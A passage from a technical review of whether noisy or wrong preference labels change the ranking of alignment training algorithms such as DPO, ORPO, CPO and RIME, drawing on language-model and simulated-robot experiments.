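| KTO | 7 → 8 | 3 → 7 | 7 → 8 | 5 → 5 |
| rDPO | 8 → 6 | 6 → 6 | 5 → 5 | 8 → 7 |
| Pairs reversed, out of 28 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

On Anthropic-HH, the dataset that prompted the worry, the order barely changes and DPO ranks first both before and after cleaning. On PKU-SafeRLHF, DPO and AOT keep the top two places, while IPO rises from sixth to third. The other two datasets have a new top algorithm after cleaning. ORPO overtakes DPO on UltraFeedback, and CPO drops from first to last on HelpSteer2. About one time in seven, two unrelated rankings of eight algorithms would agree at least as well as the two HelpSteer2 rankings do.

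These are rank reversals, but researchers who propose a new algorithm mostly want to know whether it beats DPO, and that result was much more stable. Cleaning changed it in three of the table's 28 comparisons between DPO and another algorithm: ORPO on UltraFeedback, and CPO and IPO on HelpSteer2. IPO led DPO by 0.07 before cleaning and trailed it by 0.07 afterwards, so the two were nearly tied both times.

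### Two scores that do most of the work

The other two changes depend on unusual numbers. ORPO's average reward on UltraFeedback rose from 4.040 to 6.512 after cleaning, a gain of about 2.5. The same cleaning raised the other seven algorithms' rewards by 0.03 to 0.34, and none of them scored above 4.3 on this dataset under any cleaning method. A misprint seems unlikely, because GPT-4o also gave the cleaned ORPO model a win-tie rate of 93.5% against the uncleaned one, far above any other in the benchmark. But a fault in the run, or in generating the responses that both the reward model and GPT-4o judged, could explain both results as easily as a real advantage. The extra reward models in the benchmark's appendix rescore the cleaning methods and not the other algorithms, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

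CPO's score on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.920 to 4.305 with cleaned data, while every other algorithm improved. The two judges' results conflict, since GPT-4o gave the cleaned CPO model a win-tie rate of 70.5% against the original one. Ties may inflate that figure, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse in quality.

With ORPO left out of the UltraFeedback rankings and CPO left out of the HelpSteer2 rankings, each of the four datasets has the same winner before and after cleaning. Leaving them out raises tau for HelpSteer2 from 0.36 to 0.81 but lowers it slightly for UltraFeedback, from 0.50 to 0.43, because most of the reversals there involve algorithms in the middle of the ranking.

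On the original UltraFeedback, KTO, AOT, SLiC and rDPO all score between 3.66 and 3.75. KTO fell from third to seventh after cleaning even though its score rose by 0.03. Across the four datasets, cleaning reversed the order of 24 pairs of algorithms. In 12 of these pairs, the two scores were less than 0.1 apart on at least one version of the data. In only four were they more than 0.5 apart on both versions, and all four involve CPO on HelpSteer2.

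### How noisy is a single score?

A gap of 0.1 or 0.5 could be due to chance if repeating the training would change the scores by that much. Yeh and Li report no repeated runs, but their other results give a rough idea of the variation. One of their filters compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each of the two responses, and removes the pairs that score lowest. When they used it to remove 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF, the DPO model's average reward was 7.11, 6.32, 6.93 and 6.72, respectively. Each larger share includes all the pairs in the smaller ones. It is hard to see why removing 20% should be so much worse than removing either 10% or 30%, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

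On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six committee models oppose cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27. Strangely, removing all the pairs that most of the models oppose, a larger set that includes the first, raised it to 8.48. Perhaps small changes in this dataset determine whether models trained on it refuse harmful requests or comply with them. If so, one run per algorithm is a poor basis for ranking algorithms on it.

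There is also evidence that the scores are less erratic than this. Removing the pairs that most of the committee opposed raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, many of the gains were only 0.1 to 0.3, so if luck moved each score independently by half a point, several of them should have been losses. But the scores may not be independent. Every algorithm except ORPO began from a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses of the same dataset, and if they all shared one such model, a lucky starting point would have raised all their scores together. That would exaggerate the benefit of cleaning without changing the order of the algorithms.

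### Would any change to the data have done the same?

Besides taking out wrong labels, majority removal makes the dataset smaller and, as the HelpSteer2 examples show, removes weak prompts. With 8,677 training pairs and batches of 64, one pass through HelpSteer2 is only about 136 updates, so an algorithm that learns slowly could suffer from losing a quarter of those updates even if every removed pair was bad. Training on a random subset of the same size would have shown how much of the reordering comes from size alone.

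PrefCleanBench has no such control, but the method that came second is close to one because it doesn't use the preference labels. It keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, where each tag describes something the prompt asks for. The tau between the original ranking and the ranking after this selection is 0.71 on Anthropic-HH, 0.86 on UltraFeedback, 0.50 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.50 on HelpSteer2. Across the four datasets, the selection reversed 20 pairs of algorithms, compared with 24 for the committee's cleaning. On Anthropic-HH it reversed four pairs, compared with the committee's three, and changed the winner from DPO to IPO, with IPO ahead by 0.11.

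Selecting data without regard to the labels reorders the algorithms almost as much as targeting bad labels does, which weakens the case that wrong labels caused the reversals. Wrong labels could still be the cause, since vague prompts tend to get unreliable labels and a filter on prompts may remove some of those by accident. The tag method also shrinks Anthropic-HH from 160,800 training pairs to a small fraction of that, a much bigger change than any sensible cleaning would make.

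Choosing a different dataset changes the order even more. These are the values of tau between the rankings on the original, uncleaned datasets:

| | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| UltraFeedback | | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | | | −0.29 |

The average is 0.13, compared with 0.57 between the original and cleaned versions of the same dataset. IPO is second on Anthropic-HH and last on UltraFeedback. A researcher who benchmarks only on Anthropic-HH, even with perfect labels, would learn almost nothing about how the algorithms rank on UltraFeedback. These results support the claim that researchers draw the wrong lesson from a ranking that is correct for one dataset more strongly than they support the claim that bad labels reverse rankings.

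The datasets differ in their prompts, responses, size and labellers, so wrong labels could be part of why they rank the algorithms differently. If they were a large part, cleaning all four datasets should bring the rankings closer together. Cleaning raises the average tau between datasets only a little, from 0.13 to 0.30, and most of the rise is due to CPO, which no longer comes first on HelpSteer2 while doing badly on two of the other three. Without CPO, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.32, a difference of four reversed pairs out of 126.

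### Do the changes follow the theory?

If wrong labels caused the reordering, the algorithms they harm most should gain most from cleaning. rDPO corrects for randomly flipped labels, so it should do better relative to DPO on the original data than on the cleaned data. As predicted, DPO's lead over rDPO grew after cleaning on three of the four datasets, from 1.76 to 1.90 on Anthropic-HH, from 0.45 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback and from 1.42 to 2.44 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It shrank from 0.70 to 0.68 on HelpSteer2. Only the change on PKU-SafeRLHF is large.

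rDPO trailed DPO by a wide margin on the original data, which is a bigger problem for the theory. When Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random, rDPO beat DPO in most of their tests, but it never did in PrefCleanBench. Either the wrong labels in these datasets behave quite differently from random flips, or there are too few of them to matter, or the settings did not suit rDPO. IPO should also be less affected than DPO by flipped labels, but its results show no pattern. DPO gained on IPO on two datasets and lost ground on the other two.

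Yeh and Li also noticed that AOT and ORPO mostly did better with the committee's cleaning than with the prompt filter, while KTO and rDPO generally did better with the prompt filter. They suggest that AOT and ORPO are more sensitive to noisy labels, and that KTO and rDPO are robust enough to benefit more from informative prompts. The average rewards only partly support this. The committee's cleaning was better on all four datasets for both DPO and ORPO, while for rDPO each method was better on two.

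### Unequal tuning

Yeh and Li used the same training settings for all eight algorithms, including the learning rate and $\beta = 0.1$. This doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the same value can have different effects in different losses. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight algorithms, including DPO, IPO and ORPO, and searched over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each.

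ORPO is the clearest example. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with the original single-stage ORPO, which has no $\beta$ to scale the preference term, and the model scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test that corrects for response length. When they fine-tuned the model first and then applied only ORPO's preference term, it scored 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Changing only the order of training moved ORPO from nearly nine points behind DPO to slightly ahead, with the same data and labels.

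In PrefCleanBench, ORPO used the single-stage version, while the other algorithms had a separate fine-tuning stage. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 may have lowered ORPO's performance further. In some software, $\beta$ sets the weight ORPO gives to preferences relative to fine-tuning, and Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best single-stage results with a weight of 1. If Yeh and Li used such software, their ORPO models learned mostly by imitating the chosen responses, and cleaning would affect them mainly by improving what they imitated.

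In a related set-up, adding a tunable $\beta$ to ORPO's preference term raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by another 3.5 points. The same change raised the score of ASFT, a similar single-stage algorithm, by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 43.4 points on Reddit summaries. Gains like these are far larger than most differences that papers report between algorithms.

Once every algorithm had its best settings, most of the differences shrank. On the summaries, seven of the eight algorithms won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87.2%. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, the confidence intervals overlapped and no algorithm was consistently best. With the 8-billion-parameter model, algorithms that learn from the gap between the two responses, such as DPO, IPO and ORPO, scored 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts. Those that raise the chosen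 response and lower the rejected one separately scored 13.5% to 17.3%. The first group has the four highest scores, and only one of the 70 ways to choose four algorithms from eight would give that result. The order within each group is much less certain, since each score has a margin of error of about two points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues think the second group wastes capacity. Some prompts receive high scores for all their responses and others receive low ones, and an algorithm that treats responses separately uses part of its capacity to even out these differences. On easy tasks it has capacity left over, and on very hard ones no algorithm performs well enough for this to matter, so the two groups differ only at intermediate difficulty. If this explanation is right, a ranking can change between datasets because one is harder than the other, regardless of label quality. KTO also scores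 each response separately, and it came fifth or lower on every cleaned dataset in PrefCleanBench.

Their experiments never varied the labels, so they can't show that label quality is unimportant. The tuning and label-noise explanations also overlap. A different $\beta$ can partly offset the effect of flipped labels, so a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 might suit an algorithm on the original data but not on the cleaned data. Wrong labels would then have caused the reversal, but a researcher who retuned each algorithm for each version of the data would never see it.

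### Unlucky runs

Training also depends on the random seed, the number that fixes chance events such as the order of the training examples. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which a judge labels new responses from the model during training. It compared choosing response pairs at random with an active method that picks uncertain prompts and responses with very different implicit rewards. The active method made each cycle about 20 times slower and did not consistently improve the win rate.

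Results sometimes varied widely between seeds. Training Gemma-2B, a small model, to be harmless using randomly chosen pairs lowered its accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Some runs collapsed and others were fine. With actively chosen pairs, the average change was 0.1 points and the standard deviation was 0.4. Running each method only once could therefore have shown a large difference between them or none.

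Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B showed far smaller differences, so a collapse like this may be rare in the larger model that Yeh and Li used. Yeh and Li also trained on fixed datasets, so the model's own responses did not feed back into training. Still, a single collapsed run would look much like the result on HelpSteer2, where CPO fell by 2.6 while the other seven algorithms improved. Preference training took Yeh and Li less than an hour and a half per model on four GPUs, so a few more runs of CPO on each version of HelpSteer2 would take little compute and test the largest reversal in the benchmark.

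## Experiments that vary how reliable the feedback is

PrefCleanBench compares original labels with cleaned ones, but nobody knows for certain which of its labels are right. Several experiments avoid this problem by using tasks where the truth is known, and then deliberately make the feedback worse. Researchers can then check whether worse feedback changes the methods' ranking or only lowers their scores.

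### Small models as unreliable supervisors

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, had small language models supervise larger ones in four settings:

| Task | Supervisor | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
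| BIRD (database queries) | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B |
| SaferPaca (general instructions, plus unsafe requests to refuse) | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |

A word problem has one correct numerical answer, and a database query can be checked by running it, so only SaferPaca needed a judge, GPT-4o.

The supervisor wrote demonstrations, the example answers used for fine-tuning, and labelled preference pairs. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of the small model on correct answers to half of the prompts and had it answer the other half. They trained another copy to tell correct answers from weaker ones the first copy had written earlier in its training. The supervisor's errors are structured because they come from the kinds of problem the small model cannot solve.

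When fine-tuned on the faulty demonstrations, the larger model became more accurate than its supervisor in every setting, an effect that researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. But it also reproduced some of the supervisor's mistakes and remained far less accurate than the same model trained on correct answers.

DPO was meant to close that gap but didn't. In each round, the larger model wrote three pairs of responses to every prompt, and the supervisor labelled each pair. DPO then used only the 15% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. (On GSM8K with the 7B model, accuracy after one round was 36% with those labels and 32% with all of them.) After several rounds, the models were hardly better than before DPO, and some were worse.

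On GSM8K, Ye and colleagues repeated the test with an oracle, a labeller that checks both responses against the correct answer and never makes a mistake. DPO now improved the model, whether the starting model had learned from faulty demonstrations or only from correct ones. So the supervisor's labels had kept DPO from improving these models.

### The best setting depends on the labels

Ye and colleagues blame overoptimization, in which a model trained on a learned reward improves at first but later gets worse as it exploits differences between that reward and the real goal. To limit this, DPO penalizes drift from the reference model, with $\beta$ setting the weight of the penalty.

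One experiment tested several values of $\beta$ with labels from the oracle, the small model, and an even mix of the two. Smaller values worked better with the oracle's labels, but with the small model's labels they made the trained model worse, and only a suitably large value improved it. The order of the settings reversed even though the algorithm stayed the same.

Liang and colleagues did not retune DPO's $\beta$ when they injected flips, so part of DPO's decline in those tests may have come from an outdated $\beta$.

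The drawback of a large $\beta$ is that it keeps the model close to its starting point, which here had learned the supervisor's mistakes. DPO therefore had to change the model a lot to correct those mistakes, but only a little to avoid overoptimization.

### Repairing the demonstrations instead

Iterative label refinement uses comparisons in a different way. The "labels" in its name are the demonstrations, not the preference labels. Comparisons decide which demonstrations to replace, and the model then learns from the improved set by ordinary fine-tuning. Each round has six steps:

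1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Have each model write a new answer to every prompt in the half it has not seen. On prompts it has seen, it would tend to repeat the mistakes in its training data.
4. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the current demonstration. In the simulations, Ye and colleagues skipped pairs that were too similar, such as two solutions with the same final number.
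5. Replace the demonstration where the supervisor prefers the new answer. At most 15% of the dataset may change in one round, and the choices the supervisor is most confident about go first.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the whole updated dataset.

The last step starts from a fresh copy, so the new model does not inherit the old one's errors and does not need to stay close to it.

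Ye and colleagues argue that the demonstrations will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. This needs one more condition. Let $u$ be the share of prompts where only the new answer is right, $v$ the share where only the old demonstration is right, and $c$ the probability that the supervisor picks the right one. Without the 15% limit, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

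$$c\,u - (1-c)\,v$$

If $u$ is 15%, $v$ is 10% and $c$ is 60%, the demonstrations gain 5 points. Swapping $u$ and $v$ reduces the gain to zero, although the supervisor is still right 60% of the time. So a supervisor who is right more than half the time is enough to ensure a gain only if the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones.

The formula also implies that replacing demonstrations without asking the supervisor should help a little if the new answers are better on average. When Ye and colleagues tried this, performance fell on every task. They suspect model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on unfiltered model output. Alternatively, the models in step 2, each trained on only half of the data, may have written worse answers than the demonstrations. Either way, the supervisor's comparisons were useful for refinement even though DPO could not benefit from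 them.

### How the order changed

Refinement beat DPO in all four settings. The accuracies below are for GSM8K, with the 2B model supervising the 7B model, and include three methods related to DPO.

| Round | DPO | IPO | cDPO | rDPO | Iterative label refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 36.0% | 35.9% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 35.7% | 35.4% | 34.9% | 37.4% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 35.0% | 35.6% | 33.9% | 38.5% |
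| 4 | 34.1% | 34.6% | 35.3% | 33.9% | 37.9% |

rDPO came last in every round. Yet when Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of labels at random, it had the highest average of these four losses, and cDPO had the lowest. After four rounds here, cDPO leads and rDPO trails. Five of the six pairs of losses are in the opposite order, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.67 between the two rankings.

A plausible reason for the reversal is that a supervisor that keeps failing on the same kinds of problem violates rDPO's assumption of random flips, while cDPO's cap on confidence restrains the model much as a larger $\beta$ would. But the two experiments also used different tasks and models, and here only 1.4 points separate the best loss from the worst. Even with 3,000 test questions, chance can move a single accuracy of 35% by 1.7 points in either direction. The reversal is therefore suggestive at best.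 Refinement's lead of nearly four points over DPO is more reliable.

Refinement's advantage over DPO depends on the demonstrations as well as the preference labels. When the demonstrations were faulty but the oracle labelled the pairs, refinement still improved the model more than DPO with the same number of comparisons. When the demonstrations and labels were both reliable, DPO worked well, and Ye and colleagues considered refinement unnecessary because there were no wrong demonstrations to repair. They did not test correct demonstrations with unreliable labels, so we can't tell how much of DPO's failure would remain if only the labels were bad.

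They also tested whether adding parts of the other method would let DPO catch up. In one variant, models trained on separate halves of the data wrote the responses. In another, each pair consisted of a new response and the original demonstration. After four rounds, these variants reached 33.4% and 34.8%, close to plain DPO's 34.1%. Retraining on better demonstrations seems to be what matters, not which responses the supervisor compares.

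### People in a hurry

Another experiment replaced the small models with paid workers. They had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations for general instructions, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. Llama 3 70B was trained on their work, and GPT-4o judged the results. Each method received 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds.

Refinement improved the model quickly in both rounds. DPO improved it slowly with a large $\beta$. With a small $\beta$, the model improved quickly and then levelled off. Some demonstrations were easy to improve on. For example, one worker described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation.

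These results looked most like the simulation with faulty demonstrations and oracle labels, and Ye and colleagues conclude that comparing answers was fairly easy even under time pressure. The experiment therefore supports repairing bad demonstrations, but it is a weak test of DPO with bad preference labels. The choice of GPT-4o as judge may also have helped refinement. The workers' answers were much shorter than GPT-4's answers to the same instructions, and GPT-4o may rate fuller answers higher for their detail alone.

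### Five reward models instead of one

Overoptimization also affects methods with a separate reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether using several reward models together reduces it compared with using one, both with accurate labels and with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. It was trained on human preferences and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Coste and colleagues then used these labels to train much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, and used those models to improve a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

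An ensemble consisted of five reward models trained on the same labels with different random seeds. They combined the five scores in three ways: by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, or by taking the mean and subtracting a multiple of the variance. The last two are conservative, because they penalize a response when the reward models disagree about it. An invented example shows the difference, with a multiple of one half:

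| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Response B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |

One reward model greatly overrates response B. The mean still prefers B, while both conservative rules choose A.

The experiments with best-of-$n$ sampling, the method behind "best of 128" in the DPO paper, used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles of reward models raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with accurate labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels.

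Those percentages should be read with care because they depend on where the reward scale's zero lies, which the Bradley–Terry model leaves arbitrary. Noise also lowers the baseline, which inflates percentage gains. If a single reward model scored 1.0 with accurate labels and 0.6 with noisy ones, gains of 0.30 and 0.45 would appear as 30% and 75%. Even so, noisy labels did not reverse the ranking of ensembles and single models, and they strengthened the case for using an ensemble.

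How the reward models' scores were combined also mattered more with noisy labels. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the conservative rules never led to overoptimization, but taking the mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The reward models also disagreed far more after training on noisy labels. During PPO training, their disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the language model was trained on their mean score, but rose by only about 20% when the training objective penalized disagreement.

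With PPO, the conservative rules matched or beat the average single reward model at every strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They needed a penalty weight of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, while a single reward model trained on noisy labels needed 0.2, which considerably limited its performance. For the mean, the best weight tested was 0.01 with accurate labels and 0.1 with noisy ones, so the best penalty depended on the labels, as $\beta$ did for DPO.

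Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random to imitate disagreement between human annotators, which probably overstates how well ensembles work. Reward models trained with different seeds are likely to respond differently to random errors, so disagreement between the models can signal that their scores are unreliable. If all five models had learned the same bias from the annotators, such as a preference for long responses, their disagreement would not reveal it.

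### Control tasks with five kinds of faulty teacher

Researchers who train simulated robots from preferences have studied faulty feedback in more detail. A teacher watches two short clips of the robot's movement and picks the better one. Researchers train a reward model on these choices and train the robot to maximize the reward that model predicts. The simulator has its own reward function, which is hidden from the robot, so researchers can generate perfect labels, add any errors they choose, and measure the robot's true performance at the end.

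Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around this idea. Besides a perfect teacher, it has five with a single fault each:

| Teacher | Fault |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Draws each label with the Bradley–Terry probability |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong label 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when neither clip earns much reward |
| Indifferent | Calls the clips equal when their rewards are close |
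| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The short-sighted teacher gives each time step 0.9 times the weight of the next one, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip account for about 65% of the total weight.

Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms on two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm, with ten runs each. PrefPPO trains the robot with PPO on fresh experience, while PEBBLE reuses old experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE performed better in most environments, by especially large margins on the arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers but often did badly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues describe this as a loss of performance for both algorithms, not as a change in which one performed better.

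The stochastic teacher surprisingly hurt performance, even though its errors are exactly those that the Bradley–Terry model predicts and both algorithms use that model to learn the reward. A correct model of the noise ensures that an algorithm learns the right reward only if it has enough labels, and on the walking tasks the algorithms had at most 2,000.

The ranking of the teachers did change. On Quadruped, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, the skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the perfect one. A perfect teacher must name a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the reward model then learns from a trivial difference. This supports letting annotators record a tie, which Anthropic-HH did not allow.

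Lee and colleagues also tested design choices within PEBBLE. On Quadruped, choosing clips the reward model was uncertain about worked better than choosing them at random, but choosing clips to cover many different situations did not. Uncertain pairs had an advantage even with the indifferent teacher, although that teacher called more of them equal. Asking more questions early or late in training made little difference, but Lee and colleagues tested this only with the perfect teacher.

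### Label-efficient algorithms lose their lead

After PEBBLE, researchers developed several algorithms to learn more from fewer labels. SURF uses the reward model to label extra clips. RUNE encourages the robot to explore where its reward estimates are uncertain. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the robot learns from it. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares these algorithms with PEBBLE and with a new algorithm, also called RIME, designed to handle wrong labels.

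The table shows average results for PEBBLE, MRN and RIME on four tasks. "Random flips" is the average over five flip rates up to 30%. Walker and Quadruped are walking tasks scored by reward, and the other two are robot arm tasks scored by success rate.

| Task and teacher | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, perfect labels | 877 | 914 | 959 |
| Walker, random flips | 692 | 537 | 838 |
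| Quadruped, perfect labels | 620 | 683 | 678 |
| Quadruped, random flips | 209 | 140 | 416 |
| Button Press, perfect labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Button Press, random flips | 50% | 43% | 86% |
| Hammer, perfect labels | 37% | 67% | 56% |
| Hammer, random flips | 26% | 6% | 42% |

MRN matches or beats PEBBLE on every task when the labels are perfect, but loses to it on every task when some labels are flipped. More generally, Cheng and colleagues found that some label-efficient algorithms equalled or outperformed PEBBLE at low flip rates but failed as the rate rose. They conclude that the search for efficiency had made these algorithms depend too heavily on good labels.

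This is probably the clearest rank reversal among these experiments, but MRN's lead with perfect labels could be luck on each task, because the results come from five runs that varied widely. PEBBLE's lead with flipped labels rests on more runs and is harder to attribute to luck, at least on Walker, Quadruped and Hammer. A researcher who chose MRN over PEBBLE based on the results with perfect labels would still have made a poor choice for noisy ones.

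RIME uses the reward model's predictions to detect wrong labels. It trains only on labels to which the reward model assigns a high enough probability, with a threshold that changes during training. If that probability is below one in a thousand, RIME flips the label. This works badly when the reward model is untrained, so RIME also trains it, using a reward for exploring, before the labeler is asked any questions.

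Cheng and colleagues also added standard remedies for noisy labels to PEBBLE at a flip rate of 30%. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards less extreme probabilities, had almost no effect. On Walker, PEBBLE scored 431 without it and 425 with it. Lee and colleagues had also found only marginal gains from label smoothing. A loss based on absolute error helped on all four tasks tested and raised success on Button Press from 22% to 71%, though with large differences between runs.

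The noise tests of RIME and other algorithms are easier than they appear, because every algorithm received at least twice as many labels when 20% or more of the labels were flipped. With the number of labels held constant, RIME's score on Walker fell from 909 at 10% flips to 493 at 30%. With twice as many labels, it scored 741 at 30%. The number of labels and their quality can partly substitute for each other, so an algorithm's rank at one flip rate may not hold for a dataset of another size.

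### A method for random flips meets structured errors

All of those tests used random flips, as did the design of RIME's filter. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the share of wrong labels the same and changed which pairs were wrong. These are RIME's average scores on three walking and running tasks with 30% wrong labels:

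| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| On pairs at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On clips that resemble each other | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On clips whose joint forces differ greatly | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| On clips with nearly equal predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On clips that resemble each other and have nearly equal predicted rewards | 369 | 295 | 156 |

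Each figure is the average of five runs that often differed by 100 points or more, so many of the gaps may be due to chance. The fall from 473 to 182 on HalfCheetah is too large to dismiss easily as chance.

RIME's filter has trouble catching errors on pairs whose predicted rewards are close, because the reward model gives either label about a 50% chance and a wrong label looks no more suspicious than a right one. The pairs where these errors occur also change as the reward model changes during training. But structured errors can do less harm than random ones, as on Walker, because a wrong choice between two similar clips may have little harmful effect on what the robot learns.

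In 96 comparisons on these tasks, covering eight kinds of structured error and four noise rates, RIME scored lower with structured errors than with random flips 65 times. On three arm tasks, with five kinds of structured error, it scored lower in 49 of 60 comparisons. For one of the eight kinds, Li and colleagues tried several versions and reported a different one for each task and noise rate. If they chose the most harmful versions, the results somewhat exaggerate the damage.

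Li and colleagues designed one type of error to be the worst possible for RIME. They used the true rewards to find wrong labels that the reward model would rate as plausible, which should let them pass through the filter. On Walker, however, RIME scored higher with these errors than with random flips at every noise rate, so an error that passes the filter is not necessarily harmful.

They then compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no filter. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RUNE tended to be the most stable on HalfCheetah, and SURF was often the worst, perhaps because it trains on labels from a reward model that has already learned the teacher's mistakes.

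The HalfCheetah figure is weaker evidence against RIME than it appears, because Cheng and colleagues had found RIME level with PEBBLE on that task even with random flips, at 602 to 605. Walker and Quadruped provide better evidence that the order changed. RIME had beaten every rival by a wide margin on both tasks with random flips, but with structured errors it came first in only 37% of cases on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. Those rates are still above the 25% expected if all four algorithms were equally good. RIME's filter therefore seems to lose much of its advantage with structured errors without becoming useless.

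### Two teachers with the same noise rate

Li and colleagues also used image-interpreting models from the Qwen2.5-VL family as teachers. In CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, the teacher compares two pictures of the cart and pole. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was wrong on 45.8% of its choices, which is almost as bad as tossing a coin. Training on its choices gave a final return of −201 (higher is better), while training on labels flipped at random at the same rate failed completely, with a return of −2,237.

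The difference arises because the model mostly confused pictures in which the pole leaned at similar angles. When one pole was clearly closer to upright, the model usually chose correctly, and those choices were enough to learn from. A larger model chose wrongly only 7% of the time and led to a return of −158, hardly better than the smallest model's. The larger models had only one run each, so their exact order means little, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of about 2,000 points between two teachers with the same noise rate.

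On a harder task, in which a robot arm moves a football into a goal, the same small model was wrong 46.3% of the time. The robot failed both when trained on the model's labels and when trained on randomly flipped labels. Some of the model's mistakes were on important pairs. In one case, the ball was already in the goal, but the model judged it to be out of view.

### What carries over to human labels on language models

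These experiments use one reward function to define the correct answer for every pair and treat any departure from it as a mistake. They can therefore show how errors affect an algorithm, but not what happens when annotators want different things. The annotators who re-examined Anthropic-HH disagreed mostly over taste and criteria.

Control tasks also exaggerate the harm from unreliable feedback in some respects. A robot's reward model starts with almost no knowledge and may be trained on only 500 labels. A language model is first pretrained on a great deal of text, and Anthropic-HH then supplies about 160,000 preference pairs. The robot also generates the clips for the next questions, so an early error can affect what it learns later. DPO on a published dataset has no such loop, although the repeated rounds in the experiment by Ye and colleagues do.

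For randomly flipped labels, the order of remedies seems to carry over, at least roughly, from robots to language models. cDPO makes the same adjustment as label smoothing, and it trailed DPO in the tests by Liang and colleagues. ROPO adds a term to DPO's loss that is, up to a constant, the absolute-error loss that helped PEBBLE, and the term brought a small gain with flipped labels.

Small-model supervisors are closer to the subject, since they label text. But they are weaker than the model being trained, while many current datasets use a stronger labeller, such as UltraFeedback, which was scored by GPT-4. The supervisors also learned to compare answers from pairs of correct and poor ones. People who judge a capable model face wrong answers that look convincing, as the evaluators did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not imitate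 real limits on ability, and suggest harder tasks such as competition mathematics. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's leading models need much less help with school-level word problems.

In one small test by Cheng and colleagues, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a one-legged robot that was supposed to learn backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. With 100 of these labels, RIME trained the robot to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

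The students' errors were probably concentrated on pairs of similar clips, like those of the model that judged the pole, and some may have reflected a different idea of a good backflip. If the errors had been random, this result would be remarkable, because by a standard formula 100 yes-or-no answers with 40% random errors contain only about three bits of information, as much as three answers from someone who is always right. Adding 40% random errors to correct answers would have imitated these students poorly, and would probably have made both algorithms look much worse than they were.

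## How to test algorithms so that rankings survive unreliable labels

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new preference-learning algorithm beats DPO and IPO. If it wins on Anthropic-HH, it may be the better algorithm, but the win could also come from wrong labels in the training data, a judge that shares the annotators' biases, a better-suited learning rate, or luck. No single experiment can eliminate all of these other explanations, so a good protocol has to rule them out one at a time.

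### Three versions of the training data

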